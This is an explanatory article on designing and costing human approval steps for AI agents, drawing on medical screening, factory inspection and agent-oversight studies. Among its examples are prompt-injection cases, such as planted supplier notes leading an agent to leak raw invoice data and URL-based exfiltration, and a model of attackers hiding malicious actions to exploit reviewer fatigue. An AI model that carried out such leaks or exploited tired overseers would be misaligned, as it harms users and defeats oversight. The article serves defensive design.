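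Germany's PRAIM study used AI to check scans after a radiologist had read them. The radiologist first read each scan with no suspicious spots marked. If the radiologist judged it clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed where to look and prompted the radiologist to decide again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them.

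Radiologists saw the alert on 2,233 scans and accepted it on 1,077. Of these 1,077 women, 541 came back for further tests and 204 had cancer, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Few medical warnings are right that often, which may be why radiologists gave these alerts their attention. They typically spent 99 seconds on a scan with an alert and 30 on one that the AI had not classified. If each alert added 69 seconds, radiologists spent about 13 extra minutes reading scans for each cancer diagnosed after an alert.

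The number it added is probably somewhat below 204, since a second radiologist read every scan and would have caught some of these cancers anyway. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with no increase in women recalled for tests. But radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI, and they tended to use it on scans that looked normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but adjustment is less reliable than random assignment.

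PRAIM also shows where human review achieved little. Radiologists read the 154,891 scans that the AI labeled normal in its group, spending an average of 39 seconds on each, and found 20 cancers. Reading all those scans once at that pace would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Women with one of the 20 cancers might reasonably object to leaving such scans unread, but radiologists could find more cancers by spending those hours elsewhere.

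*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the scan went to a panel discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading.

Radiologists who see the AI's answer first may follow it even when it is wrong, a risk that these arrangements partly avoid. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with a suggested grade on the screen. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the 40 in the main test were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82%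 and 46%.

That gap combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a good system. But experience reduced the effect without removing it, which helps explain the later screening studies. A safety net only prompts radiologists to look again at a scan they were about to clear, while a suggestion shown beforehand can lead them to dismiss a cancer they would otherwise have found.

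### Doctors who consult or sign off on a language model

Diagnosing a patient from their history leaves more room for argument than grading a scan, and doctors have used language models less effectively for it. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors often had a better answer available and did not use it.

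Physicians can also do worse when an AI's recommendations contain errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. That group scored 73%, while the other group scored 85%. The FDA's test for unregulated software assumes that clinicians are protected from a recommendation's mistakes if they can review it, but the physicians in this study could review everything and still scored lower when there were errors.

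There is little evidence that asking doctors for their own opinion first helps. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), by Selin Everett and colleagues, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working with a language model. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources. The order made no reliable difference, but in both AI groups the program also laid out where the two opinions agreed and differed, which may have mattered more. The AI alone scored 90%, so the trial mostly measured how well doctors accept good advice and gives less evidence of whether they resist bad advice.

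Physician sign-off goes further, since the AI conducts the consultation and the doctor approves the outcome. Google researchers tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Their system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It wrote up each case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a primary care physician could edit before approving. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other physicians did the interviews under the same restrictions. The approved decisions were better when the AI had prepared the case, and supervising the AI took less time than a full consultation.

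That result supports good preparation more than it supports sign-off. To measure what the physician's approval added, one would compare the AI's draft with the version the physician approved. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations in AI-Assisted Virtual Urgent Care Visits* (2025), a study of an online urgent-care service. Experts rated the AI's and the physicians' recommendations from 461 visits, and judged 77% of the AI's and 67% of the physicians' to be optimal.

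The comparison has serious weaknesses. K Health, which makes the software, funded it. The experts knew which recommendations were the AI's, and nobody knows whether the physicians had looked at them. If they had not, the study compared two separate opinions and did not test approval. But it raises the possibility that a person with the final say can also replace a good decision with a worse one, and counts of intercepted errors leave out such cases.

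Regular help from AI may weaken doctors' own checks over time, so patients may do better with the AI but worse when it is switched off. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). After AI assistance became routine, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4%. The study compared periods before and after, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. In a randomized trial, real-time AI assistance had raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%.

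### Which results carry over to AI agents

The stage of a check is a poor guide to its value. Barcode scans and required double-checks by a second nurse both happen just before a drug reaches the patient, but the scans were associated with far fewer errors, while the double-checks took hours of work and had no measurable effect. The hard stop at ordering changed prescriptions and delayed some treatment, but nobody showed that it prevented an injury. Checks caught additional errors when they used something the first decision had lacked, such as a wristband, a patient's face or a separately formed opinion.

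That principle should hold for agents too, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. A developer who reads an agent's explanation and then approves its command is in much the same position as the second nurse who has just heard the dose. Grigorev approved the destroy command this way. A list of the resources to be deleted, taken directly from the cloud account, would have given him a more independent check, as a patient's wristband does for a nurse.

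The barcode's success carries over less easily to AI agents. A drug order names the patient, drug, dose and time, so a scanner has exact details to compare. Users give agents looser instructions. When Yang and colleagues left the limits out of a request, software screens approved most of the actions that went beyond it, but adding one sentence changed that. Agents can have a check like the barcode's only where someone has written the equivalent of a drug order, and the check will still pass a mistake in the order itself.

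Nurses may also catch some errors because they have to read the order to prepare the dose, and an absurd order makes that harder. A person who clicks "approve" does nothing further with the command, so they can approve it without understanding it. No hospital study tested this explanation, but it fits the low detection rate of Anthropic's testers.

The hospital percentages should not be applied to AI agents. A biopsy eventually shows whether a radiologist was right, whereas an agent's deletion may be correct or disastrous depending on what the user meant. Radiologists also judge one kind of image all day, while a coding agent may edit a file, send a message and change a server within a minute. Most of an agent's edits can be undone, but an injected drug rarely can, so an agent's mistake that gets past the last check before an edit may still be easy to fix. The closest parallel to the missing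 safeguard at the bedside is therefore in the few agent actions that are irreversible.

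## How to calculate what an approval step adds

An approval step is worth the harm it prevents minus what it costs to run. For a single gate:

value = (N × b × d × L) − (N × (1 − b) × f × C) − (N × t)

- N is the number of requests, and b is the base rate, the share of them that are bad.
- d is the detection rate, but it counts only bad requests that no other check would have stopped. A nurse who notices a wrong dose just before the barcode scanner would have rejected it adds nothing to d.
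- L is the loss averted per catch, meaning the harm the action would have done minus whatever people could have recovered afterwards. Grigorev's loss was a day of downtime, not two and a half years of students' work, because AWS had a snapshot.
- f is the share of good requests that the approver refuses, and C is the average cost of each of these false rejections.
- t is the cost of the approver's time per request.

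The formula leaves out accountability, which could lower the base rate by making people prepare requests more carefully.

### What people add to a software screen

Most studies of approvers report how many bad requests the approvers stop, but not how many of those another check would have missed. Readers can calculate both from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, because Anthropic also ran its software screen, auto mode, on the same dangerous commands and published the overlap.

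| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Screen allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The screen alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring a person to approve everything the screen let through would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. People therefore stop 13.6% of the commands when they are the only check, but only a further 0.6% when they work behind the screen.

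Part of this drop is unavoidable because the screen leaves so little to catch. But people also did worse on the commands that the screen missed, stopping only six of 116 (5%). If the two checks had made unrelated errors, people would have stopped about 16, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Some commands may have looked more ordinary than the rest to both people and software.

The testers answered a normal stream of prompts that no screen had filtered first. People might examine each request more closely if a screen picked out only a few for them to see, but the experiment did not test this. In Yan's smaller study, people who saw fewer prompts did no better. People might also be less careful if they knew that a screen had already approved everything they saw.

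### Putting prices on the gate

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, and each dangerous action that gets through costs $50,000. A person whose time costs $100 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each action, so reviewing all 1,000 takes 2.8 hours and costs $278. (The person has slightly fewer actions to review if a screen comes first, but the difference is negligible.) The table also shows the result if someone can undo the damage for $500. It leaves out false rejections for now.

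| | Loss averted at $50,000 per miss | After reviewing time | Loss averted at $500 per miss | After reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person is the only check | $13,600 | +$13,300 | $136 | −$142 |
| Person reviews what the screen allows | $570 | +$292 | $6 | −$272 |

Even a careless approver is worth having when a missed error would cost $50,000 and nothing else checks the agent. The same approver adds much less behind the screen, where a miss must cost about $24,400 for the approver to break even, compared with about $1,000 without the screen. In either position, the approver isn't worth the time when mistakes are cheap to undo.

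The $292 figure is uncertain because it rests on only six commands. With so few, people's true detection rate on what the screen misses could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, which puts the loss averted between roughly $200 and $1,200. False rejections could also cancel the gain. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and if an approver refused 30 good requests and each refusal wasted five minutes, that would subtract another $250.

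Fatigue would reduce it further. Testers stopped about 5% of dangerous commands once they had answered 50 or more prompts, and someone reviewing 1,000 actions in a row would be past that point nearly all the time. At 5%, a lone approver would still avert $5,000 in losses. If the catches behind the screen fell in the same proportion, they would be worth about $210, which is less than the cost of the reviewing time.

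A better reviewer could avert far more, but even a perfect one would avert only about $11,000 per 1,000 actions, because the screen misses only 11% of dangerous commands. Suppose the screen flagged 20 doubtful requests, including half of the dangerous ones it would otherwise allow, and a person who spent five minutes on each request caught half of the dangerous ones. The reviews would cost $167 and avert about $2,750. This works only if the screen can identify which of its approvals are doubtful, and Anthropic's figures do not show whether its classifier can.

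### Why the answer is often all or nothing

Factory managers faced the same choice when they decided whether to inspect incoming parts. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, gave a rule for this in *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the rule. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part, k2 the cost of repairing the finished product if a bad part gets into it, and p the share of parts that are bad. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if p is below k1 ÷ k2, and inspecting everything is cheapest if p is above it.

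The reason is that each inspection costs the same and saves the same on average. If a manager inspects a share x of the parts, the cost per part is x × k1 + (1 − x) × p × k2. This is a straight line when plotted against x, so the cost is lowest at one end, where the manager inspects either none of the parts (x = 0) or all of them (x = 1).

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit it bought. Repairing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% were bad, but just 0.015% were. With 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting almost $18 per television. For a department store, however, checking every transaction was cheapest. Each check cost 25 cents and each mistake cost $500 to correct, so checking would pay if more than one transaction in 2,000 contained a mistake, and one in 1,000 did.

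Deming's rule assumes that inspectors catch every bad part. If they catch only a share d, the break-even rate of bad parts rises to k1 ÷ (d × k2). With a review cost (k1) of 28 cents and a loss (k2) of $50,000, a perfect approver working alone would pay off if at least one action in 180,000 were dangerous. An approver who performs like Anthropic's testers would pay off only if at least one in about 24,000 were dangerous, or one in about 1,000 if that approver worked behind the screen.

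The all-or-nothing rule applies only to requests that an organization cannot tell apart. If it can sort requests into groups, it can apply the rule to each group. A person might review every deletion in a live system but no edits to a project folder, and so review only a small share of all actions.

The rule also assumes that a final test finds every bad part before the product leaves, so a missed part leads only to a repair. An agent's actions often have no such test after them, and the loss from a missed error is then much harder to estimate. Factories can have this problem too. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's logic but notes that the cost of letting a defect through is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify.

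Even under the "inspect nothing" rule, a company still has to inspect enough to know that the supplier's error rate is stable, as SPC for Excel warns. In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice agreed with Deming's rule, but he stressed that the rule holds only if nothing made during a breakdown in the process reaches the inspector. For AI agents, the equivalent breakdown might be a new model version or an attacker who plants instructions in a web page, and a base rate measured last month would then be too low.

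Spot checks are good for noticing such changes but poor at stopping individual errors. Baudin considers a supplier that has delivered three bad parts in a million, in daily lots of 1,000. Without inspection, a lot containing a bad part would arrive about once in 249 days. To reduce that to once in 499 days, the buyer would have to inspect 510 of the 1,000 parts every day.

### Several gates in a row

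When a process has more than one approval step, the value of each depends on the others. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and makes ten serious errors, six in its plans and four while carrying them out. Each error costs $1,000 if nobody catches it. A person can review the plan, the finished work or both, and catches half of the errors present at each review. Work costs $100 an hour. An error caught in the plan wastes ten minutes of work, and one caught at the end wastes two hours.

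| Gates | Caught in the plan | Caught at the end | Loss averted, before reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 3 | – | $2,950 |
| End only | – | 5 | $4,000 |
| Both | 3 | 3.5 | $5,750 |

The final review is the better choice if there can be only one, because all the errors have been made by then. But it adds only $2,800 to a process that already has a plan review, and the plan review adds only $1,750 to one that already has a final review. The final review adds even less if the reviewer judges the work by how good the plan looked, as some developers in Dhanorkar's interviews did. It would add $1,600 if the reviewer missed all three remaining plan errors as a result.

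This example also assumes that the work does no damage before the final review. If an execution error immediately deletes a database, a review at the end is too late, and only an approval step before the deletion can prevent the loss.

In the 1960s, researchers began to calculate where to put inspections along a production line. Lindsay and Bishop showed in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme, which greatly reduces the number of plans to compare. White similarly showed in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the best plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage, so the planner only has to choose which stages to inspect.

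In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, Trippi (1968) modeled a production line with 48 stages. Each stage had a 2% chance of ruining a unit and a 5% chance of giving it a repairable fault. Each defective unit that left the factory cost $20. The costs below are for a batch of 1,000 units.

| Inspections | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $19,386 |
| One, at the end | $4,548 |
| Two | $3,775 |
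| Four (the cheapest plan) | $3,580 |
| Eight | $3,662 |

A single inspection at the end removes most of the cost, since without it 97% of units would leave with a defect. The three earlier inspections in the cheapest plan save another $968, largely because workers no longer spend time on units that are already ruined. When Trippi made each stage of work more expensive than the one before, the cheapest plan had 18 inspections, spaced closer together near the end because each wasted step cost more there.

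The exact positions of the inspections hardly mattered, as different, roughly even arrangements of six changed the total cost by less than 0.1%. Having too many inspections cost less than having too few. Eight inspections cost 2% more than the best plan, and two cost 5% more.

That last result may not carry over to human approvers, because all this early work assumed that inspectors never made mistakes. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), by Eppen and Hurst, dropped that assumption. Without it, the best policy at a stage still usually divided neatly into conditions in which to inspect and conditions in which not to, but not always.

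The calculation is much harder for a real factory than for a model. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, studied a Hewlett-Packard plant that put every circuit board through three successive tests. Testing and repair made up about half of manufacturing costs. For three types of board, they calculated that dropping one or two tests would cut the expected cost of inspection, including the cost of defects that reached customers, by 20%, 23% and 6.5%. The best tests to keep were different for each type. Managers had been leaning toward relying more on the first test and dropping the second, but after the study the plant dropped the first test for a number of its boards.

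Even with large amounts of data, Chevalier and Wein could not estimate the inputs well enough to find the best overall policy. One obstacle was that the boards reaching each test depended on the tests before it, and the plant had used only one arrangement of tests. Companies that deploy agents have the same problem. If a person and a screen both check everything, the records may show what each one stopped, but not how the person would behave without the screen.

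### When each review weakens the next

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a person's detection rate stays the same however many requests they answer, but workload can affect it. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, described a company for which the cheapest way to reach a required level of reliability was to give each inspector only 60 items a day. That figure was correct for the conditions at the time, but the company could hardly have found enough inspectors, or room for them. It improved supervision and physical conditions instead, and after a trial period the best workload had tripled.

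Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a paper from June, applies a similar idea to AI agents. In this model, a software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person, whose reliability depends on how many they have already reviewed:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The person catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews exceeds their capacity. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A person with a capacity of 25 is 80% reliable at the 35th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onward.

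Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the person, so the guard lets through fewer dangerous ones by itself, but the person misses more.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send to the person | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
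| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking for approval of everything was less safe than asking for about two-thirds. The all-or-nothing rule no longer holds because the value of a review isn't constant when each extra one makes the person less likely to catch later problems.

The result depends on the guard's accuracy as well as on the reviewer's fatigue. If the guard's scores were random, reviewing everything would still be safest, since even a tired reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. Holding back some requests from the reviewer helps only if the guard's scores identify those likely to be harmless.

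Turan states that the fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured, so the peak below full review follows from the model and is not a finding about people. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. It leaves out breaks and second reviewers, either of which could restore some of the lost attention.

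The two-thirds figure should not guide anyone's settings. Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as needing approval or blocking, so the safest share to review was close to the share that was dangerous. In ordinary use, where few actions are dangerous, the safest share to review would probably be much lower. The labels are also debatable, so a base rate can depend heavily on who decides what counts as bad. When a language model judged the same actions in three different roles, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87.

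In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a person with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions as cover. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. Its success rate then rose as more were added, reaching the same 80% ceiling as in the first case at about 250.

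If fatigue works even roughly this way, an unnecessary prompt costs far more than the reviewer's time. In the earlier example, a ten-second review cost 28 cents. If one more routine prompt lowered a lone approver's chance of catching each of the two dangerous actions by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $100.

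## How to design approval gates for AI agents

If each routine prompt makes the next decision a little worse, a designer has to decide which actions should never require a person's approval. The designer can consider whether someone can undo the action, whether it affects anything beyond the user's own files, and whether there is doubt that the user wants it.

### Which actions stop for a person

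*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five levels by how well people can recover from them and suggests a policy for each level.

| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Run |
| Restorable | The user can put the earlier state back exactly | Run, then notify the user |
| Compensable | A known further step repairs the result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
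| Hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | The action reveals information or destroys something for good | Never run without explicit permission |

An action is reversible only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Sending a message is irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may already have read it.

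An undo command is not enough, because undoing an agent's action can also destroy work that others have done since. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy also erased the colleague's edits. In another, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. Mistakes can therefore become harder to undo as time passes.

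People also disagree about how to rate an action. The researchers drafted ratings for 536 tools with help from AI. When Sufi later rated 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were riskier, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change. A company should check that something can be restored by actually restoring it.

Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi tested several policies on recorded agent runs. In 1,209 harmless runs, their own policy, which sorts by reversibility, would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a policy of asking before anything that writes data. Their policy did better on attacks, pausing before the harmful action in all 29 cases they could trace, while the simpler policy did so in 18. The whole improvement came from treating a web request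 as a possible leak once the agent had read some data. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused at those pauses.

To reduce prompts, a designer also has to consider reach and intent. The next table applies all three properties to ten actions.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does it reach beyond the user's own files? | Is there doubt about intent? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the project folder | Nothing to undo | No | No | None |
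| Edit a project file that has saved versions | Yes | No | Little | None, but a person reviews the finished change |
| Save an email as a draft | Yes | No | Little | None, but the user gets a notice |
| Book a hotel with free cancellation | Yes, until the deadline | Yes | Little, if the user set dates and a budget | None within the budget |
| Open an unfamiliar web address after reading private files | No, if the address carries data out | Yes | Yes | Software screen, then a person if it is unsure |
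| Delete old files from a shared folder | Only from a backup | Yes | Yes, if the owner is unclear | Person confirms the list of files |
| Give someone access to a shared folder | Only until they read it | Yes | Sometimes | Person |
| Send a report to an outside auditor | No | Yes | Yes, about the contents | Person |
| Put a new version of a website online | Mostly | Yes | Little | Person, after testing it |
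| Delete a live database | Only from a tested backup | Yes | Yes | Blocked unless a person approves the exact list |

Even opening a web page can leak private text, because an attacker can get the agent to add the text to the end of the address, which the site's owner then receives. The website is on the list because customers may meet a broken checkout page before its owner restores the old version. Reversibility doesn't measure how much harm an action does before someone reverses it, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* therefore sorts actions by impact as well. It also warns that categories can be so broad that they block safe actions, or so fine that keeping them up to date becomes a burden.

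*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives stricter advice. Its baseline lets agents read freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Under it, a person would have to approve the file edit and the email draft. This might suit an agent that changes a few customer records a day, but if a coding agent makes hundreds of edits, reviewers would soon start rubber-stamping them, which AWS itself warns about.

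Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits the user has set. Unusual behavior is a useful addition because the table applies to each action separately. An agent that normally deletes three files a day should stop for approval before deleting 3,000, even if no single deletion would require it.

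AWS also recommends that fixed rules decide how risky an action is, because hostile text that misleads the agent could mislead a second AI model too. OpenAI and Anthropic instead let a model make many of these decisions. A fixed rule can detect a deletion, but not whether the user meant to delete a colleague's files. Designers could combine the two approaches by letting rules set the minimum gate for each kind of action and letting the model add gates but never remove them.

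*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier between running an action and asking first, in which the user gets a notice and has a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. The action goes ahead if the user is away, so this tier suits only actions that would do little harm if nobody saw the notice. At a gate that requires approval, no response should count as a refusal. AWS likewise advises passing an unanswered request to someone else or blocking the action.

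### What the approver sees

Some requests look harmless even to a careful approver. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only." Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

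An approver who sees only the request to send the file has no reason to refuse, because the auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. Copying the rows did no harm while the file stayed with the user, and the harm comes from combining the two steps.

Hossain and colleagues designed a screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, and compared it with three simpler screens. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, which gave 960 decisions in total. The scenarios had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

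| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The details, the user's original instructions and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
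| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger follows four principles:

- Repeat the user's restriction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact action, file and recipient from the system's own records instead of the agent's description, and check again if they change after the review.
- State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. In the example, the screen explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
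- Link each claim to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The ledger doesn't label the request a violation. The approver has to compare the stated effect with the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing that information in a ledger may have helped further, since people approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger. It didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

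People refused more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed. This matters more in ordinary use, where most requests are legitimate. Suppose 1,000 requests include ten unsafe ones, and people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the study. With the ledger instead of the plain prompt, they would stop about three more unsafe requests, but they would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. A detailed screen is therefore better suited to a few serious requests than to every command.

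The system behind the ledger can also block actions by itself. In separate tests with two agents, blocking reduced the number of attacked runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 of 120 for the other. The agents also completed slightly fewer harmless tasks, down from 104 to 100 of 120 and from 110 to 106 of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block clear violations and send a person the cases where evidence is missing. But the system needs a complete record of what the agent did, and nobody has yet tested whether approvers notice when the system's summary is wrong.

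A screen like this might have shown Grigorev that the current state file came from his old computer and listed the course platform's database.

AWS would show reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action, its data sources and possible consequences. Hossain and colleagues, who designed the ledger, leave out the agent's account and rely on recorded events. Leaving it off the main screen is safer, because a persuasive explanation can make a bad action look sensible, as it did to Grigorev. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A link to the evidence is therefore useful, and the agent's reasoning can go behind a separate link.

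Reviewers can also be given too much evidence. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society primer, describes five agents that worked together to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which few people would read to check one answer. The primer recommends showing the few signs that would reveal a failure in time to act on it.

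Its example comes from a biology laboratory where agents analyze videos of fruit flies. A researcher, Ryo, looks at a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. But it would miss an error that shifts every label by one video frame, because the plot would still look right. Checking only the final answer can fail too. In another task, an agent used one fly's data for the whole group, and the result was close enough to pass.

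### What an approval covers

An approval should cover one exact action. Suppose a user approves sending report.csv at 10:00 and the agent rewrites the file at 10:01. The name and recipient are the same, but the user hasn't seen the new contents. *Guarded Commits* proposes storing a short code calculated from the approved file's contents. A separate program recalculates the code just before the action and blocks the action if the code has changed. That program also holds the password or key for the action, so the agent can't take the action on its own.

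A single approval can cover a large action if the action is specified exactly. A user might approve the deletion of 40 named files with one click, which is less tiring than answering 40 prompts and safer than giving the agent permission to "delete old files." If the agent adds a 41st file, it has to ask again.

The buttons on an approval prompt affect what a user can agree to. Wang and colleagues found that some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while administrators of Cursor can also choose a warning or an extra approval step. *Guarded Commits* adds an option to edit, and the approval then covers the edited version. A user who likes most of a proposal can therefore fix its mistake instead of accepting it or stopping the work.

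Standing permissions save time, but they should come from a person. An agent shouldn't conclude that it may publish a page because the user approved a similar one yesterday. AWS allows standing permission for routine work if it is limited to a particular command, kind of input or resource, and if someone can inspect and withdraw it. It advises against permissions that cover every future action of one type. The riskiest operations should have no standing permission, or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals.

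*Guarded Commits* is stricter about reusing an earlier decision. The relevant circumstances must match exactly, the same policy must apply, and the original reviewer must still have the authority to approve. The system then makes a new record for the new action. To remove a gate, someone has to write a rule stating which cases may skip review, which checks replace it and which errors those checks could miss, even if people have a long history of agreeing with the agent. A rule for documentation changes, for example, might list the permitted files and exclude anything that affects passwords.

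Because of this strictness, people save no time if no two cases match exactly. The evidence, from a reconstruction of 271,035 past decisions and tests on artificial workflows, shows that such records are feasible, but not that they prevent more harm than ordinary approvals. The case for checking a file again just before sending it doesn't depend on that evidence, because the check adds no work for the approver unless the file has changed.

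### How approvers stay able to judge

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who supervise AI do less of the underlying work, so they lose practice and lose track of the details. This leaves them least prepared when the agent makes a rare, serious mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

They also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Companies use people's ratings and approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward those qualities and make the next system's mistakes harder to notice.

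Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize during the work, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. There is little evidence so far. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference in the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Judging by the colonoscopy study, doctors may get worse at detection on their own after regularly using AI.

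Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools help, but argue that they won't solve the whole problem, because no display can give an exhausted person a rest or supply expertise the person lacks. They therefore propose changes to both software and working conditions. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test these proposals.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Have approvers record their own view before they see the agent's | Mixed results in other AI-assisted decisions |
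| Ask approvers a question about the plan's assumptions | Reduced overreliance in one experiment on writing tasks |
| Group related actions into one review | Mitchell and colleagues give reasons but no test |
| Schedule breaks, and rotate people between tasks | Reasons drawn from research on fatigue, but no test on agent approvals |
| Have people regularly do the work without AI | Reasons drawn from research on lost skills, but no test on agent approvals |
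| Track whether approvers stop asking for more information | A new idea that nobody has tested |

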